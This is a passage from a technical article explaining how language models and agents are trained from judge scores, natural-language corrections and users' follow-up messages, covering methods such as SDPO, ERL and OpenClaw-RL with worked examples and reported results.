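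Shang and colleagues reached 81.2 per cent with a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, by changing the judge's input. With GPT-5's original instructions, the same model reached only 67.3 per cent and approved 63 per cent of the bad actions. Their system divides a finished rollout into groups of steps that share a subgoal, and judges each action in light of the later steps in its group. OpenClaw-RL's judge can't do this because it scores each turn from the next state alone, before the later steps are available.

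Key actions are easier to judge than ordinary ones. Wan and colleagues had people label all 5,634 steps in 278 deliberately difficult attempts. Only about 500 steps were errors, so a judge that approved everything would be right about 90 per cent of the time. They therefore measured how well judges found the errors. The best judge found 43 per cent of them, and about half of the steps it flagged were not errors. Yet agents trained with Wan and colleagues' own 9-billion-parameter judge succeeded on 3.3 percentage points more of the test tasks than agents trained with hand-written checks. That judge scored both steps and whole rollouts, and it was much better at whole rollouts.

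A judge's leniency matters less when there is a group to compare with, because subtracting the group's average removes much of it. Suppose a judge approves 90 per cent of the steps in successful rollouts and 60 per cent of those in failed ones. With three independent votes per step, a step from a success gets a higher average than one from a failure 66 per cent of the time, and a lower one only 7 per cent of the time. Wang, Xie and colleagues prove that with enough independent votes, the step from the success almost always gets the higher average, provided the judge approves steps in successes more often than steps in failures.

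A live conversation has no group of answers to compare. If the judge scores approval as +1 and disapproval as −1, and approves 60 per cent of bad answers, their average score is +0.2, so the typical update makes them slightly more likely. They lose ground to good answers only because good answers, at 90 per cent approval, average +0.8 and gain faster.

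## How is a correction turned into training for particular words?

A score of −1 makes every token of an answer less likely, including the tokens that were right. A correction contains more information, but it is a sentence, and the policy gradient requires a number for each token. Researchers have addressed this in two ways. The model can use the correction to rewrite the answer and then train on the new text, or it can keep the old answer and rate its tokens again with the correction in its context.

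### Training on rewritten answers

The first method was to have a model rewrite the text using the correction, then train on the rewritten version. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), paid annotators read 5,000 machine-written summaries of Reddit posts and described the most important shortcoming of each. A language model used the post, the summary and the comment to write five new summaries, then picked the one that best took the comment into account. The researchers trained GPT-3 to produce that summary from the post alone, because nobody will supply a comment when the model is in use.

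Human evaluators preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 31.3 per cent of the time. For a model trained on human-written summaries, the figure was 28.9 per cent. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the difference may be due to chance. The rewriting step also lost much of the feedback. The chosen rewrite addressed the annotator's main point only 57 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for rewrites by a model that hadn't seen the comment.

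In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) applied the same method to programs, where tests can check the rewrite. In one example, a function meant to add the three lowest positive numbers in a list instead added the three lowest numbers, and the annotator pointed out that it had to ignore zero and negatives. A model trained on 44 human repairs then rewrote other failing programs, and the researchers kept one correct rewrite for each of 78 tasks.

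After training on those 78 programs, a 6.1-billion-parameter model solved 36 per cent of test tasks in a single attempt, up from 26 per cent. Training on people's own repairs for the same tasks gave 33 per cent, and training on the benchmark's official solutions gave 22 per cent. Chen and colleagues suggest that the rewrites were easier to learn from because they were closer to what the model would have written.

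All this depends on a model that understands the correction. When Chen and colleagues paired each program with a comment about a different program, the share of programs that an untrained model could repair in ten tries fell from 13.8 to 4.0 per cent. Scheurer and colleagues asked GPT-3 models of several sizes to delete particular offensive words from a sentence. The largest, with 175 billion parameters, did exactly as asked 38.5 per cent of the time, while the next largest did so 8.2 per cent of the time. Much smaller models can now follow such instructions, which makes it practical for one model to both interpret feedback and learn from it.

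### Rating the old answer again

Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from Hübotter and colleagues, uses the same model as both student and self-teacher. The student answers a question in the usual way. When feedback arrives, the trainer puts it into a new prompt together with the question. The trainer then feeds the self-teacher this prompt, followed by the student's old answer, and records the probability it gives to each token of that answer. The model doesn't have to write a new answer.

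A model can compute these probabilities for a whole text in one pass, but it has to generate new text one token at a time. Rating an old answer therefore takes much less time than writing a new one.

In an example Hübotter and colleagues ran with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the task is to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The student writes `list(range(1, n + 1))`, which includes n because Python's `range` stops just before its second number. The feedback is "Don't include n." The correct code is `list(range(1, n))`, so the mistake begins at the plus sign.

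Suppose the student gave the plus sign a probability of 0.60 at that position and the closing bracket 0.05. With the feedback in view, the same model gives them 0.06 and 0.40. The advantage of each token is the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. These probabilities are invented, but the self-teacher in the real example located the error in the same place:

| Next token after `range(1, n` | Student | Self-teacher | Advantage |
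|---|---|---|---|
| `+` (the student's choice) | 0.60 | 0.06 | log(0.06 / 0.60) = −2.3 |
| `)` | 0.05 | 0.40 | log(0.40 / 0.05) = +2.1 |
| All other tokens together | 0.35 | 0.54 | log(0.54 / 0.35) = +0.4 |

The function's name and the word `return` are about as likely with the feedback as without it, so their advantages are close to zero. The advantage of the 1 after the plus sign is probably also close to zero. The 1 is part of the mistake, but it is the obvious way to continue once the model has written `n +`. Because the self-teacher rates each token given the tokens before it, the penalty falls mainly where the answer first went wrong.

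GRPO would give every token in this answer the same advantage, which would be 0 if every attempt in the group had failed. SDPO could still use each failed attempt for training, because the feedback doesn't depend on the results of the other attempts.

In this example, the self-teacher gets only three words of feedback and must work out what they imply without seeing a corrected program. Hübotter and colleagues trace the underlying idea, self-distillation, to Charlie Snell, Dan Klein and Ruiqi Zhong, who in 2022 trained a model to keep behaving as though certain text were in its prompt after that text was removed. SDPO does this with feedback that differs for each answer.

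### Why this is still a policy gradient

SDPO trains the student to predict what the self-teacher predicts. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the KL divergence between their predictions, added up over the positions of the answer:

L(θ) = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y<t) ‖ π(· | x, f, y<t) )

Here x is the question, f is the feedback, and y<t is the part of the student's answer before position t. Both distributions come from the same model, but the trainer treats the self-teacher's as fixed and adjusts only the student's. Otherwise training could also reduce the loss by teaching the model to ignore the feedback.

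To see what reducing this loss does, take a single position. Let p(k) be the student's probability for candidate token k, and q(k) the self-teacher's. The loss at this position is Σ p(k) · log( p(k) / q(k) ), which comes to about 1.13 in the example. Since p appears twice in each term, the gradient has two parts:

∇L = Σ ∇p(k) · log( p(k) / q(k) ) + Σ p(k) · ∇ log p(k)

The second sum is zero. Each of its terms equals ∇p(k), and because probabilities always add up to 1, their changes add up to 0. In the first sum, ∇p(k) can likewise be written as p(k) · ∇ log p(k). Training moves against the gradient of a loss, so the direction of the update is

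−∇L = Σ p(k) · A(k) · ∇ log p(k), with A(k) = log( q(k) / p(k) )

This has the form of the policy gradient used in GRPO, with the log-ratio as the advantage. Trainers can therefore keep their existing RLVR software and replace only the advantages. The derivation treats the student's answer as fixed, so it ignores how an early token affects which later positions the model reaches. Hübotter and colleagues tried a version that accounts for this effect and found no measurable gain.

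The sum runs over every token the model could have written, not just the one it did write. In the example, the update lowers the probability of the plus sign and raises that of the closing bracket, which the student never wrote there. But the sum weights each candidate by the student's own probability, so a good replacement to which the student assigns a very low probability gets only a weak push at first. A vocabulary can contain more than 100,000 tokens, and storing both sets of predictions for every token would take too much memory. SDPO therefore compares the predictions individually for the student's 20 or 100 most likely tokens and groups the rest together, as the table does.

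Hübotter and colleagues also tested how much it matters that each word gets its own advantage. They trained Qwen3-8B on 131 programming-contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. One version used the full comparison of candidates, another used only the most likely token at each position, and a third averaged the advantages over the whole answer, giving every token the same value, as in GRPO. The full comparison did best and the average did worst, but even the average did clearly better than GRPO. So the gain came partly from the feedback's content and partly from applying it to the right words.

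The self-teacher shares the student's weights, so it improves as the student does, but this can make training unstable. When the self-teacher used the student's latest weights at every step, accuracy reached only 36.1 per cent before training broke down. Accuracy reached 48.8 per cent when the self-teacher kept its original weights, and 49.3 per cent, which is hardly better, when its weights moved 1 per cent of the way towards the student's at each step.

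### Which feedback helped most?

The self-teacher's prompt can include two kinds of information besides the question. One is the program's output, such as an error message or a failed test with the expected result. The other is a successful attempt at the same problem, if the student has produced one in the current group. Hübotter and colleagues compared the two on the programming problems and also tried adding the student's failed answer to the prompt.

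| What the self-teacher sees | Self-teacher's own accuracy before training (%) | Student's accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Program output | 32.5 | 39.9 |
| A successful attempt | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| Both | 42.5 | 48.3 |
| Both, and the failed answer | 39.3 | 44.5 |

The first column of figures shows how often the model solved the problems when it wrote new answers from the self-teacher's prompt. Adding program output to a successful attempt barely changed this figure, but it raised the student's final accuracy by 5.7 points. A likely reason is that program output and successful attempts cover different problems. In the prompt template that Hübotter and colleagues describe, program output appears only when no attempt in the group has succeeded. On the hardest problems, the prompt can therefore include an error message when there is no solution to show, although the message may be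 a weak substitute.

Including the failed answer in the self-teacher's prompt did harm. It biased the self-teacher toward that answer, and the share of its new answers that produced the same output as the original failure rose from 10 to 30 per cent. The student also tried a narrower range of answers. The self-teacher still rates the failed answer, but that answer comes after the prompt, as if the model were writing it for the first time.

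These accuracies come from problems the model had practised on, though training used only half of each problem's tests and the final score used all of them. The comparison therefore shows which feedback helps a model master a set of problems, but not how well it would then do on new ones.

Hübotter and colleagues also compared rating with rewriting on the same problems. For rewriting, they had the self-teacher write new answers and trained the student to imitate the successful ones, much as Chen and colleagues had done. This used twice as many generated answers and reached 42.7 per cent, against 48.8 per cent for SDPO. The imitating student also lost slightly more of its other abilities, averaging 41.4 on unrelated tests, compared with 42.4 for SDPO and 43.5 for the untrained model. One explanation is that imitation shows the student what a good answer looks like, but not what to do differently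 where its own answers go wrong.

Rewriting has an advantage that these figures don't measure. Tests can reject a rewritten program before the model trains on it, which usually filters out misunderstood corrections. SDPO applies the self-teacher's ratings without checking them, so if the feedback is misleading or the model misreads it, the model is trained on the error. This may be why SDPO helps little with small models and did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter one.

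The self-teacher can still be useful on problems it can't solve. Hübotter and colleagues selected 19 hard problems, and on 15 of them the self-teacher produced no correct program at the start, even with feedback. SDPO solved all 19 in at least some runs by repeating the cycle of attempt, feedback and rating. Recognising one mistake in a program is easier than writing a correct program, and each round of training could remove some of the mistakes.

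### The user's next message as feedback

Conversations have no tests or successful attempts to show the self-teacher, but users often reply. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses these replies in place of program output. The self-teacher receives the conversation up to the user's request, followed by a note containing the user's later message and the instruction to "use this to guide your answer". The model then rates the tokens of its original answer, which it gave before seeing that message.

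In one example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The model writes "YES, water is wet", and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the comma after "YES" had a probability of 0.70, which falls to 0.02 once the complaint is added to the model's context. The comma's advantage is then −3.6. "YES" keeps its high probability, so it isn't penalized, whereas a judge's score of −1 would have penalized it as much as the rest of the reply.

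Kleine Buening and colleagues simplify the update by adjusting only the tokens that the model wrote. They prove that this gives the same update on average as comparing all candidates, but each individual update contains less information. An update here makes the comma less likely but doesn't identify stopping after "YES" as the better choice. The model learns to prefer stopping there when it happens to do so on another occasion and gets a positive advantage for it.

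The method needs no judge or rule to sort replies into good and bad. This helps when the user changes the subject, which the judge in OpenClaw-RL has to classify as either a success or a neutral event. In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a user asks for an email about the status of a project and then asks, "What is 27*4?" The multiplication has no bearing on the email, so the self-teacher's predictions hardly differ from the student's and the advantages are close to zero. After some unrelated messages, tokens for which the model's predictions had been uncertain got slightly positive advantages. These are selected examples from one model, so they show that irrelevant messages can produce almost no training signal, but not how reliably this happens.

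Corrections are harder to handle when the user has changed their mind. When a user asks for a formal, professional rewrite of an email, words such as "Hey", "Quick" and "Just" get strongly negative advantages. Kleine Buening and colleagues count this as success, since the model will write more formally the next time the user needs help with a work email. But if the user first wanted an informal draft, then decided to send it to someone more senior, the informal words were right when the model wrote them. Unlike the judge, the self-teacher receives the original request and may take it into account. But it still rates the answer using information the student didn't have, and training can pass on that information in unwanted ways.

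Delayed complaints remain a problem too. If the self-teacher rates only the message just before the complaint, the blind edit in the invoicing example again goes unpenalized. If it rates everything the agent did since the user's request, the complaint could lower the probability of the tokens that began the edit. Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples are plain answers without tools, where this question doesn't come up. Their tests include logs of real conversations, where the gains were mostly small.

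### Does the log-ratio measure what the user wants?

Kleine Buening and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that the method serves the user's interests. It supposes that each answer y to a request x has some value to the user, r(x, y), which nobody observes, and it makes two assumptions about o, the user's next message:

p(o | x, y) ∝ p(o | x) · exp( r(x, y, o) )

π(y | x, o) ∝ π(y | x) · p(o | x, y)

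The sign ∝ means "proportional to". According to the first line, users tend to send the messages that are worth most to them, given the answer they received. According to the second, the self-teacher treats the message as evidence in the way that Bayes' rule prescribes, so that answers become more probable if they make the message more likely. It then follows that, averaged over the messages a user might send,

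log( π(y | x, o) / π(y | x) ) = r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

The left side is the advantage of the whole answer, so under these assumptions, raising that advantage also raises the user's hidden reward, apart from the log Z term. Kleine Buening and colleagues call the assumptions idealised and present the result as an interpretation, not a guarantee.

Even as an interpretation, it has gaps. Z averages exp(r) over the messages the user might have sent regardless of the answer, but it still depends on the answer. Suppose one answer is worth 5 to the user and another is worth 1, whatever the user writes next. Then log Z is also 5 and 1, so both answers get an advantage of zero. The formula rewards an answer for changing what the user says next, which doesn't necessarily make the answer good.

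The second assumption also conflicts with the YES-or-NO example. Suppose the model gives a wordy answer 80 per cent of the time, and users complain about 30 per cent of wordy answers and 1 per cent of one-word answers. By Bayes' rule, a complaint should raise the probability that the answer was wordy from 80 to 99 per cent. Training on that would make the model wordier. The real self-teacher lowers the probability because its prompt presents the message as guidance for the answer, and the model follows it as an instruction. The case for the method therefore depends on how models respond to that prompt, which only experiments can show.

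### Reflecting and trying again

Other researchers have kept the rewriting and built it into reinforcement learning. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method of the same name (ERL), in which the model attempts a task and receives feedback and a reward. If the reward is low, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and how to do better. It then starts the task again with the reflection in its prompt, and the second attempt gets its own reward.

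Three kinds of text now need training, and all of them can use the ordinary policy gradient. Each attempt gets the reward it earned, and the reflection gets the reward of the attempt that followed it, so the model also learns to write reflections that help. A further step trains the model to reproduce successful second attempts without the reflection:

L(θ) = −E [ 1(r₂ > 0) · log π(y₂ | x) ]

Here y₂ is the second attempt and r₂ is its reward. The factor 1(r₂ > 0) is 1 if that reward is positive and 0 otherwise, so failed attempts contribute nothing. This is the method of Scheurer and colleagues, except that the model's own reflection replaces the human comment.

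Shi and colleagues compared ERL with GRPO on two grid puzzles and a question-answering task with a search tool. In Sokoban the player pushes boxes onto targets, and in FrozenLake it crosses a grid without falling into holes. The model didn't know the rules and had to infer them from what happened. To keep the amount of computing similar, GRPO got ten attempts at each task, and ERL got five first attempts and five second ones. The table gives the average reward after training, which for the puzzles is the share of games solved. For the last column, the model saw its whole first attempt and a general request to improve, but wrote no reflection.

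| Task and model | GRPO | ERL | ERL without reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Sokoban, Olmo3-7B | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| FrozenLake, Qwen3-4B | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| FrozenLake, Olmo3-7B | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Question answering, Qwen3-4B | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Question answering, Olmo3-7B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

ERL's largest gain over GRPO is in Sokoban with Qwen3-4B, where GRPO learned little because almost every attempt failed. About two thirds of the gain comes from letting the model try again with its first attempt in view, and the rest comes from the written reflection. In FrozenLake, however, the same model did worse when trained with retries but no reflection than when trained with GRPO. ERL added much less on question answering, where GRPO already received partial credit for partly correct answers.

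ERL can also store reflections that led to success and show them to the model in later tasks. This made little difference in most tests, and in Sokoban the Olmo model did slightly better without it (0.24 versus 0.20). Shi and colleagues suspect that a weaker model sometimes stores a mistaken lesson and keeps applying it.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes two methods. One trains the model to make its first answer match the one it gives after receiving a critique. The other trains the model to predict the critique, which also lets it criticise and revise its own answers when no critic is available.

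Like GRPO, ERL has to run a task more than once from the same starting point. SDPO can learn from a single attempt, so it suits conversations better. In ERL's imitation step, the model also learns nothing from a task until a second attempt earns some reward. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) removes that requirement by training the model on the retrospections it writes, whether or not they would have led to a successful retry.

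## How are scores and corrections combined in one training run?

OpenClaw-RL uses both scores and corrections in the same weight update. Few replies contain a usable correction, so training only on corrections would ignore most conversations. Corrections are still useful because a score doesn't include the reason an answer failed.

### How one turn travels through the system

Wang, Chen and colleagues built OpenClaw-RL from four parts that run at the same time without waiting for each other, so the assistant keeps answering users while it trains. One part serves the model, another tracks the conversations, a third runs the judge, and the fourth updates the weights. In the experiments with personal assistants, the system used eight graphics processors, with four for training, two for answering users, one for the judge and one for the self-teacher's ratings.

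Suppose the agent edits `invoice.py` and the user replies, "you should have checked the file first." The serving part answers this message. Meanwhile, the judge takes the message as the next state of the agent's previous turn, votes on a score and looks for a correction. That turn joins a queue if it has a score of +1 or −1, a correction, or both. Once the queue holds 16 turns, the trainer updates the weights and sends them to the serving part.

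### Extracting a hint

To find a correction, the judge checks whether the next state contains anything that would have improved the agent's turn. If so, it writes a hint of one to three sentences, and the system collects up to three alternative hints for the turn. The self-teacher then sees a hint, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues show their self-teacher the user's raw message. A hint can leave out irrelevant remarks, but the judge can misread the user when writing it.

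For tool-using agents, the judge has stricter instructions. The hint must be one short sentence and can't include numbers, code or results that appear only in the tool's output. Otherwise the self-teacher might favour stating a result before calling the tool, and the student would learn to guess. So the judge couldn't reveal that the function's real name is `read_date`. It would have to write something like "check that a function exists before calling it", which is also more widely useful.

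### The combined loss

In the first version, from March 2026, Wang and colleagues added the two signals together to get one advantage for each token:

A = w₁ · r + w₂ · log( q / p )

Here r is the judge's score, and p and q are the probabilities that the student and the self-teacher give to the token the student wrote. Both weights, w₁ and w₂, are 1. The revised version keeps these weights but adds two separate losses:

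L = w₁ · L(score) + w₂ · L(correction)

The correction loss now covers the student's k most likely tokens at each position, with k = 4 in the main experiments. Each of these tokens, v, gets the advantage

A(v) = p̄(v) · clip( log( q(v) / p(v) ), −C, +C )

p̄(v) is the student's probability for v, rescaled so that the k probabilities add up to 1. The clip function caps the log-ratio at C in either direction. If a turn has no hint, the correction loss is zero and only the score counts.

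Adding the score loses some of the correction's precision. A turn the user corrects will usually also get −1 from the judge, and that −1 applies even to tokens the correction doesn't change. The score is therefore most useful on turns that have no hint.

### Why the self-teacher must stay close

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, studied what happens when teacher and student disagree. They used separate teacher models, which rate the student's tokens in the same way as a self-teacher. A 1.5-billion-parameter student practised mathematics with one of two teachers. The first was the same student after further reinforcement learning, and the second was a related 7-billion-parameter model with slightly higher test scores. The student closed more than 80 per cent of the gap between itself and the first teacher, but it didn't improve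 with the second.

Li and colleagues tracked the share of the student's most likely tokens that were also among the teacher's most likely ones. This overlap rose from about 72 to over 91 per cent in the successful run and stagnated in the failed one. Training only on the shared tokens, which held at least 97 per cent of both models' probability, worked nearly as well as training on all of the student's 16 most likely tokens. As in SDPO, words that the student would almost never write get only a weak training signal.

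Given a correct and an incorrect answer, the failed teacher still gave the correct one a higher average rating 75 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the successful teacher. Li and colleagues suspect that its ratings of individual tokens partly cancelled out in the update, though they haven't tested this.

Long answers make the ratings less reliable. When the teacher took over a student's answer after the first 1,000 tokens, it improved accuracy by 37 percentage points, compared with 2 points after 16,000 tokens. In training runs that allowed 15,000 tokens, instability began at the ends of answers and spread towards the beginning. Agents could be more exposed to this problem because their tasks can produce much longer texts.

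### Choosing a hint by overlap

A self-teacher has an advantage over these separate teachers because it is the same model as the student, so most of the disagreement comes from the hint. For each candidate hint, OpenClaw-RL counts how many of the student's top four tokens at each position are also in the self-teacher's top four, and it keeps the hint with the highest total.

In this example, each word is one token. At the position in the invoicing agent's turn where it chooses an action, the student's top four tokens are `edit`, `open`, `run` and `search`. At the position where it names the function, they are `parse_date`, `read_date`, `format_date` and `get_date`.

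| Hint | Self-teacher's top four for the action | Self-teacher's top four for the function | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Open the file before editing it" | `open`, `search`, `edit`, `list` | `parse_date`, `read_date`, `format_date`, `load_date` | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| "Use the function read_date" | `edit`, `open`, `run`, `search` | `read_date`, `self`, `invoice`, `str` | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| "Apologise and be more careful" | `sorry`, `first`, `let`, `open` | `parse_date`, `read_date`, `format_date`, `get_date` | 1 + 4 = 5 |

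The system keeps the first hint. A variant chooses a hint separately at each position, so it would use the second hint for the action and the third for the function. But these are the positions where those hints leave the student's top four unchanged, so the student may learn little from them there.

The same problem affects the main method. A useless hint such as "answer the user's question" could leave the top four unchanged at every position and get the highest possible total. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) found that students improved most with teachers whose overlap started out moderate and rose during training. OpenClaw-RL has no upper limit on overlap, so it depends on the judge to reject useless hints.

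### Capping the log-ratio

The second safeguard is the cap, C, which is 1 for personal assistants. The next table shows its effect on the action in the example, using the first hint and invented probabilities.

| Token | Student | Self-teacher | Log-ratio | Capped | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `edit` | 0.70 | 0.05 | −2.64 | −1 | −0.70 |
| `open` | 0.20 | 0.80 | +1.39 | +1 | +0.20 |
| `run` | 0.06 | 0.01 | −1.79 | −1 | −0.06 |
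| `search` | 0.04 | 0.10 | +0.92 | +0.92 | +0.04 |

Without the cap, the advantage of `edit` would be −1.85. If the self-teacher gave `edit` a probability of one in a million, the log-ratio would be about −13, and this one position could dominate the update. With C = 1, the absolute values of the advantages at one position add up to at most 1, the magnitude of a score of +1 or −1.

Wang and colleagues tested the cap, with C = 2, on an agent that used tools to solve mathematics problems. Without the cap, answers kept getting longer, and by the end half of them reached the length limit, compared with a fifth when the cap was used.

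### How much do the safeguards matter?

In the personal-assistant test, a language model played three users who shared one assistant. A student wanted answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading comments, and a teacher wanted friendly ones. Simple markers such as bold text, a minimum length of 100 tokens and phrases like "well done!" determined whether an answer met these preferences, which the users didn't mention in their opening messages. The table shows the average number of sessions, across users and five runs, before the assistant's first answer was acceptable in three sessions in a row.

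| Training signal | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 14.1 | 15.8 |
| Corrections only | 29.7 | 29.9 |
| Both, one hint per answer chosen by overlap | 10.3 | 12.5 |
| Both, hint chosen at each position | not reported | 12.4 |
| Both, random hint | not reported | 16.1 |
| Both, with k = 2 instead of 4 | 20.2 | not reported |
| Both, with k = 20 instead of 4 | 9.8 | not reported |

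The combination was fastest for both models, but only with the right settings. With random hints, it was no better than scores alone. With k = 2, it was clearly worse, mostly because the student needed 30.4 sessions instead of 11.6, possibly because the plain wording the student wanted was often not among the two most likely tokens. In larger training runs on mathematics problems, random hints also made training less stable, and choosing one hint for the whole answer was more stable than choosing one at each position.

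Li and colleagues also found little benefit in using more than four tokens. In their experiments, using only the token the student wrote worked about as well, but in OpenClaw-RL it raised the average to 31.0 sessions, possibly because single-token estimates are noisier and OpenClaw-RL's small updates leave little data to average out the noise.

The two versions of OpenClaw-RL disagree about which signal is stronger. In the first version, Wang and colleagues scored how well the assistant matched a user's preferences, and got these results:

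| Training signal | After 8 updates | After 16 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Corrections only | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Corrections alone eventually did far better than scores alone here, but in the later tests they took about twice as many sessions as scores alone. The measure and the method both changed between versions, so the results don't show which signal is better. Combining the two did best in both versions.

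Wang and colleagues also report that, on mathematics problems, the combined loss did better than outcome rewards alone or outcome rewards with step scores. In these tests the judge was larger than the model being trained, and for problems without tools it was also given the correct answers. Some of the gain may therefore come from the judge's extra ability or information.

### How SDPO keeps its self-teacher stable

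SDPO addresses instability by limiting how fast the self-teacher's weights or predictions can change. Without a limit, an error in one update also affects the ratings used for the next, and training eventually breaks down.

Hübotter and colleagues got their best accuracy on the programming problems with a trust region, which keeps the self-teacher's predictions close to those of the original model:

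q ∝ q₀^(1−α) · q_θ^α

q₀ is the prediction of the original model with the feedback in its prompt, q_θ is that of the current model, and α is 0.01. Suppose the original model gives two tokens 0.5 each, and the current model gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The combined self-teacher gives them about 0.51 and 0.49, so even a large change in the student has little immediate effect on the ratings.

The trust region reached 50.6 per cent, compared with 36.1 for a self-teacher without a limit and 48.8 for a fixed one. The 1.8-point lead over the fixed self-teacher could be chance, since the standard errors over three runs were 0.9 and 0.7 points.

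A self-teacher that changes too little could hold the student back. Li and colleagues took a model that had improved through reinforcement learning and trained it towards its own earlier version, which had no extra information, and the model lost nearly all of its gains. But in SDPO, a student ended up solving more problems than its fixed self-teacher could, so an old model can be a useful teacher when it is given feedback.

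### Does adding the score help?

Hübotter and colleagues also mixed SDPO's advantage with GRPO's:

A = λ · A(GRPO) + (1 − λ) · A(SDPO), with λ = 0.9

In the earlier programming example, the extra plus sign had an SDPO advantage of −2.3. If GRPO gives the failed attempt an advantage of −0.25, the mixed advantage for that token is 0.9 · (−0.25) + 0.1 · (−2.3), or about −0.46, and the two signals contribute almost equally. A correct token with an SDPO advantage of zero has a mixed advantage of about −0.23, all of it from GRPO.

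The mixture did much better than SDPO alone with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, but slightly worse with an 8-billion-parameter one. Hübotter and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between bias and noise. GRPO's advantages are noisy, but on average they point towards higher reward. The self-teacher's advantages are less noisy but may be systematically wrong, especially if a small model misinterprets the feedback. The researchers suggest that the plain score can hurt a stronger model's training more than it helps.

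In OpenClaw-RL, by contrast, adding scores helped even a 32-billion-parameter model, so model size can't be the whole explanation. The difference more likely comes from how often corrections are available. SDPO's self-teacher gets either test output or a successful solution after almost every programming attempt. This feedback already shows whether the attempt worked, so the score adds little. Most conversational turns contain no correction, and without scores OpenClaw-RL would learn nothing from them.

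The tasks differ too. A programming error may lie in a few characters, so lowering the probability of the whole program also penalises a lot of good code. The simulated users mostly objected to features of the whole answer, such as its tone, format or length, so a single score penalises less good material. The weights may also matter, since λ = 0.9 strongly favours GRPO and a smaller GRPO share might not have hurt the larger model. Neither set of experiments separates these explanations. Withholding feedback from most of SDPO's attempts would test the first explanation, because the score should then begin to help.

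### When the two signals conflict

The score and the correction can push the weights in opposite directions. *CORD* (2026) reports that the gradients from the two signals opposed each other in 48.2 per cent of 2,741 comparisons made while training a small model on a simulated shopping site. Two unrelated directions would oppose each other about half the time, so this suggests that the signals had little in common, not that they were systematically opposed.

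A self-teacher can conflict with the score, for example by favouring a token in an answer that turns out to be wrong. Self-distillation then makes that token more likely despite the failure, as *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) points out. The paper keeps GRPO's advantage for the whole attempt and uses the self-teacher only to divide the credit or blame among the tokens. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation*, also found that plain self-distillation penalises failed attempts too little, and they change the loss according to the outcome.

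The score also shows which tasks are worth practising. If a model succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts at a task, the standard form of GRPO in effect weights that task by √(p(1 − p)). The weight is 0.5 for a task the model solves half the time, 0.22 for one it solves 5 or 95 per cent of the time, and zero for one it always or never solves. SDPO treats all these tasks alike, according to *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026), which proposes adding GRPO's weighting.

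Setting the two weights to 1, as OpenClaw-RL does, doesn't guarantee that both signals influence the model equally. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) describes training in which the reward's gradient was orders of magnitude larger than the teacher's. The model could then drift away from the teacher even though the combined loss was meant to bring them closer.

A simpler solution is to use only one signal for each task. *I-SDPO* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses self-distillation when every attempt in a group fails and GRPO when at least one succeeds. This raised average accuracy on science questions to 70.3 per cent, from 56.7 with GRPO alone. *GIFT* (2026) instead reduces the teacher's influence to zero during training. Both methods rely on corrections mainly while the model can't yet solve a task. A live conversation has no group of attempts from which to tell when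 the model can solve a task, so OpenClaw-RL keeps applying corrections at full weight for as long as users supply them.

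## Can an agent learn from what happens next when nobody judges it?

Scores and corrections use only part of the information in a next state. The next state also shows what the action led to, and an agent can learn from that even if nobody judges the result.

### Treating the result as the goal

In 2017, Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced hindsight experience replay for agents that receive a goal with each task, such as a position for a robot arm to reach. If the arm ends up somewhere else, the algorithm stores the attempt a second time, with a state the arm did reach as the goal, and rewards it as a success (*Preliminary Tests of the Anticipatory Classifier System with Hindsight Experience Replay*, 2026). *ARCHER* (2018) says the method can handle sparse rewards because it gives the agent a more even mix of successes and failures to learn from.

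In 2023, Tianjun Zhang and colleagues did the same for language models by rewriting the instruction to fit the answer. If a user asks for dates with the day first and the coding agent puts the year first, the attempt fails, but the model can still train on it as a correct response to "put the year first". The method still needs a way to recognise which instruction an answer fits, and many failures, such as an edit that calls a missing function, fit no instruction worth learning.

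### Trying what the expert didn't do

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, use next states without changing the goal. They start from demonstrations, which are records of an expert completing tasks. The usual way to train on these is imitation, which makes the expert's action aᵢ more likely in each state sᵢ:

L(imitation) = −Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Training this way gives a model no examples of what happens after a mistake. So Zhang, Chen and colleagues return to each state in the demonstrations, have the model try several other actions there, and record what follows. They use these records in two ways.

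One is prediction, which they call implicit world modelling. The model learns to produce the text of the next state:

L(prediction) = −Σ log p(sᵢʲ | sᵢ, aᵢʲ)

Here aᵢʲ is the j-th alternative action in state sᵢ, and sᵢʲ is the next state that followed it. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the text that actually appeared. The training records also include the expert's own actions. After one pass through them, the model trains on imitation as usual. Because the same weights predict next states and choose actions, learning what actions lead to may improve the model's choices.

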